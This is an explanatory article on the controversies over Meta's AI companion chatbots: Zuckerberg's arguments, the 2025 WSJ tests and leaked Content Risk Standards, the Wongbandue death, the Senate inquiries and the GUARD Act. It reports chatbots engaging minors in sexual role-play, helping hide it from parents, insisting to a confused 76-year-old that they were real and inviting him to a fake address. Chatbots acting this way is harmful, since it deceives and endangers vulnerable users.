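# Mark Zuckerberg and the controversies over Meta's AI companion chatbots

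## Zuckerberg's case for AI companions and the chatbots Meta built

Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta has been adding AI chatbots to those apps since 2023. In April and August 2025, the Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported that some of the chatbots had held romantic or sexual conversations with minors, that internal rules had permitted some of this, and that Zuckerberg had pushed for fewer restrictions. US senators opened inquiries, Meta changed its products, and a New Mexico court issued an order in August 2026.

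Zuckerberg has publicly defended the idea behind the dispute. He thinks that many people will want an AI companion, a chatbot for friendship, emotional support or romance rather than tasks, and that they will mostly be right to want one.

### The argument and its numbers

Zuckerberg made the case at greatest length in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Mark Zuckerberg* at the end of April 2025, a few days after the Journal's story. Patel asked how to keep people's relationships with AI therapists, AI friends and "maybe more" healthy. Zuckerberg said that people "know what's valuable in their lives," and that when a product's designer thinks a habit is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right. He added that ruling things out in advance "often cuts off value." He acknowledged that something bad occasionally happens in a product and said good design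 should minimize it.

Zuckerberg said that the average American has "fewer than three friends" and wants "something like 15," and that AI could meet some of that demand. People were already asking Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant, how to handle a hard conversation with a girlfriend or a boss, and he expected this to become "really compelling" as the system got to know each user. He said AI would "probably not" replace in-person contact, because physical company is better when people can get it, but many can't get enough. Virtual girlfriends and therapists carry a stigma, but he predicted that society would find the vocabulary to explain why using them is rational. His main complaint about the existing products was that they looked crude, and he wanted an always-on video chat with a figure that gestures.

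The following month he told an audience at the payments company Stripe that people would want a system that understands them "in the way that their feed algorithms do" (Fortune, 2025). The comparison is revealing because a feed algorithm learns from what holds a person's attention.

Neither Patel nor Zuckerberg mentioned children in this part of the interview, even though the case for deferring to users' judgment is weakest when the user is 13.

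The friendship figures don't hold up well either. Zuckerberg named no source. Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Television*, a blog post about the interview, traces the first figure to a 2021 survey from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Its Survey Center on American Life interviewed 2,019 adults, and 49 percent of them reported three or fewer close friends, according to The Independent. The median was therefore three or four, and the survey asked about close friends, while Zuckerberg spoke of friends in general. Later surveys look less bleak. When Pew Research Center asked 5,057 adults in July 2023, 53 percent had between one and four close friends, 38 percent had five or more and 8 percent had none. *The American Friendship Project* (Pennington, Hall and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,243 adults about friends in general, and about half reported six or more.

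The figure of 15 is shakier. Pixel Envy attributes it to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar and notes that other researchers dispute it. Dunbar was also estimating how many fairly close relationships a person can keep up, not how many a person wants. Pennington and colleagues asked something close to the second question, and over 75 percent of their respondents were satisfied with the number of friends they had, though over 40 percent wished they were closer to those friends. The unmet want is therefore mostly for more closeness with people already in one's life. Zuckerberg's example of rehearsing a hard conversation addresses that want, unlike his arithmetic about missing friends.

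### What Meta built

Meta launched the Meta AI assistant in September 2023 together with 28 AI characters, chatbots with names and personalities. Some had the faces of celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Kendall Jenner but used invented names. In July 2024 Meta replaced the celebrity characters with AI Studio, a tool that lets users in the United States make and share their own characters and lets influencers build chatbot versions of themselves. That September Meta added licensed celebrity voices to the assistant, including those of John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench. It released a separate Meta AI app in April 2025. Zuckerberg told Patel that by then almost a billion people a month were using the assistant, mostly inside WhatsApp.

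Teenagers could use the assistant with an ordinary account, which Meta allows from age 13. Their access to characters kept changing. Accounts registered to minors could reach user-made characters when the Journal ran its tests, but 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends*, a critique of the Patel interview, described AI Studio as already closed to minors. Meta later revised teenagers' access again.

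To see where a rule about romance would take effect, it helps to know how such a character works. Underneath is a large language model, in these years one of Meta's Llama models. Engineers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and a model at that stage will continue a love scene as readily as a recipe. Several layers then go on top:

1. Safety training. Staff and contractors grade sample replies against written guidelines, and engineers adjust the model toward the replies that pass. Meta's guidelines included the Content Risk Standards, the document that Reuters later obtained.
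2. Persona instructions. The character's maker writes a name, a description and some directions on how it should talk. The software puts this text in front of every conversation, out of the user's sight.
3. Filters. Separate, usually smaller models label what the user sends and what the chatbot is about to send back, and block whatever falls in a forbidden category. Meta publishes one called Llama Guard.
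4. Account checks. The app looks up the user's registered age and decides which characters to offer and which rules to apply.

Meta could put a ban on romantic role-play with minors in a character's persona instructions, a filter, an account check or the guidelines used to grade replies for training. A ban in the persona instructions applies to only one character, and a persistent user can often get a chatbot to ignore its instructions. A filter covers every character, but only if it is set to treat romance with a minor as a violation. An account check depends on Meta knowing who is a minor, and children lie about their age. The guidelines matter most, because the other layers tend to follow them. If a flirtatious reply to a child is acceptable under the guidelines, graders pass it, training reinforces it, and a filter built to the same standard lets it through.

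A company can also choose how warm its chatbot is toward users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the internal activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user: joking, claiming feelings, confiding and showing personal interest. They could add or subtract any amount of that direction, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), without making the model less coherent. When they scored 100 models from various companies on this scale, the median 2025 release scored about +0.28, and models had become warmer every year since 2023.

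### Why critics expected weak guardrails

Critics argue that building AI companions gives Meta's staff a constant reason to keep the chatbots' guardrails loose, whether or not anyone intends harm. Guardrails are the rules and filters that limit what a chatbot will say. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and that income grows with the time people spend on its products and with what the company knows about them. People may spend longer with a chatbot that acts like a friend or a lover than with one that answers questions, and they tell it more. By this argument, guardrails reduce both the time spent and the information shared, because each refusal ends a conversation the user wanted to continue.

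John Herrman of New York magazine, whom Pixel Envy quotes, saw in Zuckerberg's AI plans a wish to make Meta's platforms "even more effective at holding attention" and at targeting advertising. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters in August 2025 that the best way to sustain usage is to prey on people's desire for validation. The child-safety group Common Sense Media tested several companion apps from other companies and advised in April 2025 that nobody under 18 should use them, in part because their design encourages emotional dependence. Pixel Envy also points out that people were spending a smaller share of their time on Meta's own networks looking at posts from their human friends. A company chart from the government's antitrust case against Meta showed that this share fell over two years from 22 to 17 percent on Facebook and from 11 to 7 percent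 on Instagram.

Some of the criticism goes beyond what Zuckerberg said. Kim Samuel (2025), who founded the Belonging Forum, took him to be arguing that the answer to isolation may lie outside traditional policy such as reinvesting in communities, but Zuckerberg said nothing about policy in that exchange with Patel.

Zuckerberg's reply to the attention argument is thin. Patel raised a version of it with him, worrying that people would end up "totally reward-hacked by our technology" and pointing out that TikTok users may not be happy with the time they spend there. Zuckerberg answered that "people have a good sense of what they want" and would not like devices that compete for their attention all day. He also said that advertising lets a company offer people a free service. Both answers assume that people benefit from what they keep using, which the critics deny.

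The incentive is real, I think it is fair to say of any advertising business, but an incentive is not a decision.

Loose rules also hurt Meta through lawsuits and lost trust, and only records of its executives' decisions can show which consideration prevailed. The New Mexico case produced some of those records.

### What studies of companion use have found

Researchers have begun to test Zuckerberg's guess of "probably not." Companions seem to help in the short run. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person.

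The results are worse over longer periods. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to versions of their adjusted Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment had grown. People felt sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, by about 6 points on average, and that sadness increased over the month. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

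Participants grew more attached to the chatbots while enjoying them less, which weakens the principle that users know what is valuable to them. The results also complicate the critics' case, because moderately warm models scored highest on both appeal and attachment, and the most intense ones put people off. A company seeking engagement would therefore not simply make its chatbots as intimate as possible.

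The most direct evidence on whether chatbots displace human contact comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The study surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular service for chatting with invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.14 to −0.17, depending on the measure), and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. The effects are small, and nearly two-thirds of the original sample had dropped out. Because the study measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, it cannot easily tell whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots.

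In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to try to separate the effect of chatbot use on loneliness from the reverse. More social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation. It did not when they used a broader measure of social connection, though feeling disconnected did predict more chatbot use. Folk and Dunn urge caution about both results. Together, the studies suggest that "probably not" is optimistic, but they don't refute it.

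The trials by Kirk and colleagues and the survey by Folk and Dunn enrolled only adults, but the Meta controversy centers on teenagers. Roughly three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, according to a national survey that Zhang and colleagues cite.

### From companions to a personal agent

Zuckerberg makes a broader pitch in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026. He promises everyone a personal agent, software that carries out tasks as well as talking. He says it will work around the clock "to improve your relationships, health, career, finances" and more. He no longer cites the friendship figures, but he still defers to the user and now makes that part of his definition of alignment, the field's term for making AI systems behave as intended. Agents, he writes, should "share a person's goals and values, not our company's." He grants that there are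 "important legal and safety boundaries" but doesn't say where romance or children fall within them.

In the essay, Zuckerberg responds to people who distrust Meta by promising a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information, and by giving the company's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models. He does not address the business incentive. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, pointed out that the roughly 6,500-word essay never mentions advertising.

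Sherry Turkle, who has long studied people's attachments to machines, told Fortune (2026) that the plan was "a dystopian view of a human future" because it hands an assistant things that other people savor. A critique in Tech Policy Press linked personal agents to chatbot companionship and warned of individuals "becoming less dependent on other people."

Meta released its agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, at first only in the United States. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for them (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Associated Press). Meta presents it as a helper with plans and errands rather than as a friend. The headline of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as "Built for Everyone," but Meta offers it only to people 18 and over.

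## What the Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported in 2025

Zuckerberg's case for AI companions assumes that users know what is good for them. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal and Reuters looked at users for whom that assumption is weak. Journal reporters posed as teenagers and recorded what Meta's chatbots would do. Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for the chatbots, along with the messages one of them had sent to a confused 76-year-old, who had a fatal fall on the way to meet it. The Journal's evidence about the chatbots' behavior is harder to reconcile with Reuters's evidence about Meta's policy than one might expect.

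### The Journal's tests

The Journal published its story on April 26, 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexual Conversations with Underage Users*, worries among Meta's staff prompted the Journal to set up accounts for users of various ages and hold hundreds of conversations with the chatbots. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* reports that the work took months and that the testers posed as 13- to 17-year-olds. They tested the Meta AI assistant, including its licensed celebrity voices, and AI characters that users had made.

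Meta's software could detect a tester's age because some accounts listed a minor's birthdate and, in some conversations, the tester stated an age. Meta therefore could not blame a false birthdate for what followed.

Both the assistant and the user-made characters engaged in sexually explicit role-play with these accounts, and sometimes steered toward it, according to Engadget's *Meta’s AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations*. Nusca (2025) noted in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* that the celebrity voices did the same, even though the actors' contracts restricted such use. Six members of the House of Representatives summarized more of the findings in a letter to Zuckerberg, which appears in the Office of Rep. Kathy Castor's *U.S. Rep. Kathy Castor Leads Colleagues in Urging Meta Halt Deployment*. Some chatbots worked the user's age into the scenario and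 discussed how to keep parents from finding out. Some popular characters posed as children or teenagers, so that adults could engage in sexual role-play with a simulated minor. Meta employees had warned the company's leadership about both problems, according to reporting quoted in the letter.

In a few conversations, the chatbot's replies described the scenario as a crime, so the model had the relevant facts about age and law. No instruction, filter or account rule ended those conversations.

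### Meta's reply and the 0.02 percent

A Meta spokesperson called the Journal's testing manipulative and said the newspaper's use of the product was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." Nusca pointed out that Meta did not deny the chatbots had behaved as described. Meta said sexual content made up 0.02 percent of the responses that Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18 over a 30-day period, according to Dataconomy's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025).

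Meta's figure is one response in 5,000, but it counts responses rather than children, and the total includes homework answers and recipes. If a million teenagers each received 100 responses in the month, 20,000 of those 100 million responses would be sexual at Meta's rate. Such responses come in runs, so they might belong to 1,000 long conversations or to many more short ones. Without the real total, nobody outside Meta can say how many minors were involved. The figure also depends on what Meta's classifiers counted as sexual, and it presumably leaves out romantic talk that never became explicit. It would also leave out teenagers who had registered as adults.

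Still, Meta had a point about frequency. The Journal's testers chose what to type and were looking for failures, so their results couldn't show how often an ordinary 15-year-old's conversations with the chatbots turn sexual. But a manufactured test was a suitable way to find out whether anything in the product would stop such a conversation.

The complaint about manipulation is weaker because the testers did not need elaborate tricks. The chatbots sometimes escalated the conversations themselves, and Gizmodo observed that some user-made characters put sexual material up front. According to Common Dreams, the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action ran a separate test earlier in 2025, posing as a 14-year-old, and reported that Meta AI encouraged the fictional teenager to pursue a relationship with an adult. The group was also looking for failures, but it found this one independently.

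Meta called the problem hypothetical, but it also cut off sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* found that by the following Tuesday, users whose accounts had a minor's birthdate got an error page when they tried to open AI Studio on Instagram. In the Journal's later tests, however, the chatbots still often allowed sexual fantasy conversations with users who claimed to be underage, according to NDTV's *Meta Allows Facebook, Instagram AI Chatbots To Have Sex Talks With Children*.

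### What the Journal's sources said about Zuckerberg

The Journal's account of Zuckerberg's role relied on unnamed "people familiar with the decision," who said he had pushed to loosen the guardrails and make the chatbots as engaging as possible. They also said Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. NDTV relays a remark that Zuckerberg reportedly made at an internal meeting: "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss out on this."

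In the passage that 404 Media quotes, the Journal did not claim that Zuckerberg wanted the exemption to cover minors. An exemption meant for adults could still reach children if nobody built an age check. Failing to build one would be negligent, but it would be a different decision from permitting sexual role-play with 14-year-olds.

A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked adding safeguards, according to Engadget, whose summary of the denial did not address the alleged exemption. Ella Irwin, Meta's head of generative AI safety, had already said at the South by Southwest festival in March 2025 that guardrails across the industry had been an "overcorrection" and that many companies were rolling some of them back. She was talking about freedom of expression, and did not mention romance or Zuckerberg in the remarks that 404 Media reported.

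Officials differed in how much they relied on the story's unnamed sources. Three days after it ran, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2025), the Senate sponsors of a children's online safety bill, treated Meta's "decision to loosen content guidelines" as fact in a letter to Zuckerberg. In a May letter published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), a group of state attorneys general more cautiously asked Meta whether it had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play.

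### The Content Risk Standards

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," the rules that Meta's staff and contractors used to decide what chatbot output was acceptable. Reporter Jeff Horwitz, who had obtained the document, had also written the Journal's April story before joining Reuters. He and his colleague Engen Tham won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting for their work on Meta, which also covered fraudulent advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes republish the two chatbot stories among the winning entries.

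The document ran to more than 200 pages and, by its own account, had been approved by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist. It listed sample requests with possible responses, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable, sometimes with a reason. For the image request "kids fighting," a picture of a boy punching a girl in the face was acceptable, but a realistic picture of one girl impaling another was not. For a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the document suggested deflecting with an image of the singer holding an enormous fish. TechRadar's *Meta’s AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety* notes that this image appeared beside the unacceptable one.

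Meta's guidelines allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," but made it "unacceptable to describe sexual actions to a child when roleplaying," as quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. They permitted remarks on a child's attractiveness, with an example involving an eight-year-old, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Their sample lines for role-play with minors included physical intimacy leading up to a sexual act, but did not describe the act itself.

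Meta doesn't allow children under 13 to hold ordinary accounts, but its rules specified what a chatbot could say to them.

The other rules that Reuters described follow a similar pattern:

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a child | Romantic or sensual talk | Describing sexual actions |
| Race and other protected characteristics | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech outside this exception, including dehumanizing people |
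| Medicine | A false statement about how doctors treat advanced colon cancer | Definitive advice, in words such as "I recommend" |
| False stories about a living person | An invented illness, with a note that the story is untrue | The same story without the note |
| Violent images | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw | The man attacking her with it |

Meta's guidelines allowed a chatbot to recommend healing crystals for cancer, even though this was "obviously incorrect", because Meta had no policy that required information to be accurate.

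Most of these rows set a limit on how far an output may go. That approach is workable for violent pictures, where people disagree about degree, but it works badly for romance between a chatbot and a child, where most parents would object to the first step. Someone applying it to every subject could have arrived at the rule on children without asking whether the conversation should take place. This is a guess about how the passage came about, and Meta has not offered a fuller explanation.

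### "Erroneous"

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and role-play romantically with children. Spokesperson Andy Stone said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies prohibit content that sexualizes children, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters asked about, had no comment on the race example and declined to provide the new version.

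The passages were written deliberately, since the manual stated a rule, set a limit to it and gave several examples on each side. "Erroneous" could still be true in a narrow sense. People who sign off on a 200-page manual don't read every line with equal care, and the passages may have contradicted a policy written elsewhere. The timing is worse for Meta. The Journal had publicized sexual role-play with minors in April, and the company had changed its products in response, yet the rule permitting romantic role-play with minors stayed in the manual for more than three more months, until a reporter asked about it.

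According to the document, acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable," so a grader who allowed a flirtatious reply might still have ranked a plainer one above it. The document also doesn't show how many children received flirtatious replies. But it is strong evidence of how the chatbots were meant to behave. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called documents like this "some of the best documentation out there" of how such systems can be expected to behave, and regretted that companies keep them secret.

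It also fails to explain the Journal's worst results, which were sexually explicit conversations, because the standards forbade describing sexual acts to a child. Meta therefore seems to have had two separate problems. Its written rules allowed romance with minors, and its software did not reliably enforce the ban on describing sexual acts to them. If the exemption the Journal's sources described applied to everyone, it may account for some of the gap between the rules and the chatbots' behavior, but no published part of the standards confirms this. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded the missing material when he opened a Senate inquiry, including filter specifications and the instructions Meta gave its evaluators.

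Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots generate some of this material, such as the passage on race. She said the law is unsettled when a platform produces troubling content itself rather than allowing a user to post it, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question."

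Meta's habits come from two decades of moderating what billions of people write. A company that does this tolerates a great deal, partly because removing a post silences somebody. A chatbot that declines to write a racist paragraph silences nobody, since the user can still write one. The difference is sharper when the user is a child, because a platform that hosts a predator's messages has failed to catch a third party, while a chatbot's messages come from the company's own product.

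### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Horwitz's second story that day was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, who had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the focus to work. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighborhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

On Facebook Messenger he came across "Big sis Billie," a character that Meta had made itself, although users had made most of those on its platforms. It was a variant of the older-sister persona that the company launched with Kendall Jenner in 2023 and kept running after retiring the celebrity versions. His family gave Reuters the full transcript, which is only about a thousand words long. His first message was the letter "T," apparently a typo. Every reply after that was flirtatious, his daughter Julie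 said.

He called the chatbot his sister and suggested that she visit him. He also wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. Reuters found that he never asked for romance. The chatbot still said it had feelings for him, turned the talk of a visit into a plan, and told him several times that it was real. When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York City, an apartment number and a door code.

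On the evening of March 25 he set off for the train with a suitcase. His wife had hidden his phone, his daughter had pleaded with him, and his son had called the police, who said they couldn't stop him. He fell near a parking lot in New Brunswick, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people. It said only that Big sis Billie was not Jenner and did not claim to be her.

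Meta's rules allowed the chatbot behavior that led up to the fall, though the chatbot didn't cause the fall and one death can't show how common such harm is. Reuters found no rule in the standards against a chatbot claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet users. The standards allowed romantic role-play with adults, and still did after Meta removed the passages on children. When a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta personas four months after the death, they still proposed themselves as love interests, suggested meetings unprompted and insisted they were real. At the end of August, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that Meta's chatbots regularly misled teenagers in the same way.

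Robert Mahari of Stanford's Codex center argued in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that most of the proposed remedies concern age, and that none of those would have helped a man of 76. He worried that lawmakers would focus on age checks and leave adults with few safeguards, although anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable. He also doubted that a one-line disclaimer would help much, since the companion can contradict it.

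The transcript supports his account. A notice at the top warned that AI had generated the messages, and "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name. The first few replies pushed the notice off the screen. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the name. New York requires chatbots to disclose what they are at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, but Wongbandue's chat already began with a disclosure. A rule against claiming to be human would have covered the crucial moment, when he asked whether the chatbot was real. "Why did it have to lie?" his daughter said. She and her mother told Reuters they don't oppose AI, only the way Meta is using it.

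### Complaints about boring chatbots

Reuters also cited unnamed current and former employees who had worked on the design and training of Meta's AI products. They said the rules reflected an emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 meetings with senior executives, Zuckerberg scolded product managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on Zuckerberg's reported remarks.

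This agrees with the Journal's account but is not fully independent confirmation, because the same reporter wrote both stories and may have spoken to some of the same people. Reuters also did not report whether its two sources attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards. The exemption for explicit role-play comes only from the Journal's sources.

Neither the Journal nor Reuters reported that Zuckerberg asked for chatbots that could be romantic with children. His reported complaints could still have led to the rule if managers concluded that caution would get them into trouble and wrote the manual accordingly. Or the people who wrote it may not have considered what he wanted. The standards list the departments that approved them, but nothing Reuters published from the document shows that Zuckerberg read it. Internal emails that later became public in the New Mexico case provide more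 direct evidence about his role.

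## The Senate's inquiries and Meta's changes to its chatbots

In April 2025, senators began sending Meta letters asking for records of this kind, well before the New Mexico case made any public. One of the senators had objected to the chatbots on the day Meta announced them. Meta repeatedly changed its chatbots as the letters arrived, although no federal law required it to.

### Letters to Zuckerberg

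Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Zuckerberg on September 27, 2023, three days after the Journal reported that Meta planned dozens of chatbots to attract younger users. Markey (2023) urged the company not to release any of them until it understood how they would affect young people. He worried mostly about advertising and privacy. A child might not notice that a friendly reply was an advertisement, and a chatbot that seemed like a real person could keep children on the app longer and learn more about them. He also asked for any research Meta had done on the chatbots' social and emotional effects, though he didn't foresee romantic role-play.

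Meta rejected a complete pause, according to iHeart's *Markey Urging Against Meta Chatbots For Minors* (2025). In its reply, the company also called it "imperative that we also take feedback and build models on data from teens." Markey says Meta ignored his question about research.

After the Journal's story, Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote to Meta asking it to stop deploying chatbots that could hold any sexual or romantic conversation with a minor, and to send records of its decision-making by May 13, 2025. Meta's manual went on allowing romantic conversations with minors until August. The senators' request makes it harder to excuse that passage as something nobody had reason to check.

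Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, opened his inquiry on August 15, the day after Reuters published the rules. Hawley wanted to know whether Meta's AI products enabled exploitation, deception or other criminal harms to children, and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He gave Meta until September 19 to produce:

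- every draft and final version of the Content Risk Standards;
- a list of the products they governed, with the enforcement rules and protections for minors;
- safety reviews and incident logs, plus anything prepared for senior leadership on the risks;
- drafts of its statements to users, advertisers, Congress and regulators;
- records of who had decided to revise the standards, when and why.

The material for senior leadership bears most directly on Zuckerberg, because it could show whether anyone had warned him. Hawley also told Meta to preserve messages on personal devices used for company business. His office's press release, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), went further than the evidence by accusing Meta in its headline of training chatbots "to Target Children." The leaked rules allowed flirtatious replies to children but did not direct the chatbots to seek children out.

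Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, followed within days with a bipartisan letter. *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* (Chalfant, 2025) names ten signatories, including Hawley and one other Republican. They mainly asked for policy changes: no targeted advertising to minors, a system for referring users to mental health care, and more spending on research into child development. Meta answered that its policies prohibit "content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors." That wording doesn't clearly cover a chatbot courting a child without becoming sexual, which the manual had permitted.

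On September 8, Markey (2025) went further than his colleagues and asked Meta to keep minors off its chatbots until it could show that they would not endanger children's privacy and safety. He also asked Meta to tell him by September 29 how an example got into the Content Risk Standards, whether the employees who probe the chatbots for weaknesses used the document, and whether a chatbot would stop or flag a conversation if the user said they were under 13.

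### The hearing and the demand for documents

Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on September 16, 2025. According to his office's *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025), Zuckerberg declined an invitation to testify. He was free to decline because an invitation, unlike a subpoena, is not legally binding.

Three parents testified about children who had used Character.AI or ChatGPT, so the most painful evidence concerned Meta's competitors. One mother, speaking under the name Jane Doe, said that within months of downloading Character.AI her son was having daily panic attacks, had stopped eating and had harmed himself. Accounts like hers can't establish how often companion chatbots do such damage, or how much of it a troubled teenager would have suffered anyway, but they widened the inquiry from Meta's chatbot rules to the industry.

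Two days later Hawley demanded that Meta, Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap hand over communications about chatbot policies by October 17. In the letter, which appears in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), he offered to discuss confidentiality agreements for proprietary material.

Little is publicly known about the documents Meta gave the subcommittee. Hawley's office told Business Insider in late September that the company had missed the first deadline, and Meta told the outlet that it had since delivered a first batch. The subcommittee has apparently published no findings. Because Hawley offered confidentiality, the lack of published findings doesn't prove that Meta withheld the important records. But the inquiry has not publicly established who approved the passages on children, which was Hawley's first question.

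The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, began a separate inquiry on September 11, 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from them and limit their effects on children. The inquiry is a study rather than a prosecution and still appears to be open. The commission's study of social media companies' data practices took almost four years, and at that pace this one would end in 2029.

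### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, lists the bill's main provisions. The bill would bar companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate personal relationships or emotional interactions. It would require every chatbot to tell users of all ages that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. A company would face criminal penalties if its chatbot engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them toward self-harm or violence. Medill reports that the bill would also require all chatbots to verify users' ages.

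The bill's criminal provisions address conduct like the sexually explicit role-play in the Journal's tests, but The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* describes the offense as a knowing one, so prosecutors would have to show what the company knew. Romantic talk that stopped short of sex would not be a crime, but the ban on companions for minors would cover it. As introduced, the bill also barred chatbots from claiming to be human when a user asks, as Big sis Billie did with Wongbandue.

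Critics object first to the age checks. A child can type a false birthdate, so real verification requires an identity document, a face scan or something similar. The company can't tell who is a child without checking adults too, so someone asking an assistant about a medical problem would first have to prove their age. People would lose their anonymity, and the checks would create a store of sensitive records that thieves could target. Ambrose (2026), who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many chatbot bills copy age verification and blanket bans from social media policy, where they were ineffective. Ambrose prefers transparency, better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

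The Meta case supports only part of this. The Journal's testers got sexual role-play on accounts that listed a minor's birthdate, so better age checks alone would not have stopped it. They would help with teenagers who register as adults and so are not covered by Meta's rules for minors. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), about its settlement with other states, argues that app stores should verify users' ages and pass them on to developers.

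The other objection is about free speech. Civil liberties and privacy groups told lawmakers that the bill's language was too broad. It could cover an encouraging tutoring program or a general assistant that tells a sad teenager it is sorry, since both simulate emotional interaction of a sort. Minors also have free-speech rights. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. By that logic, the GUARD Act's rules on sexual content would be easier to defend in court than its ban on AI companions. Courts have not yet settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

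The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026, after what Hawley called, in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry." The full Senate had apparently not voted on it by late 2026.

By then it also had competition from other bills. One that Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced in July would bar chatbots from romantic interactions with children and require parental safeguards, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). A rule against romantic interactions addresses what Meta's manual allowed more directly than a ban on companionship does, and it would restrict fewer harmless products. The House passed its own package of child-safety measures in June, which several senators called "toothless," and in August a Senate committee advanced four rival proposals,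 some of them covering chatbots, as reported in Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. State legislators have been busier, with nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by Ambrose's count. A New Mexico judge has already ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualized chatbot interactions with children in the state.

### New rules for teenagers

Meta made its first broad change two weeks after Reuters published the leaked rules. The company said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers and to direct them to professional help instead, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). It also blocked teenagers from using characters with names such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl," limiting them to characters focused on education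 and creativity. Spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes."

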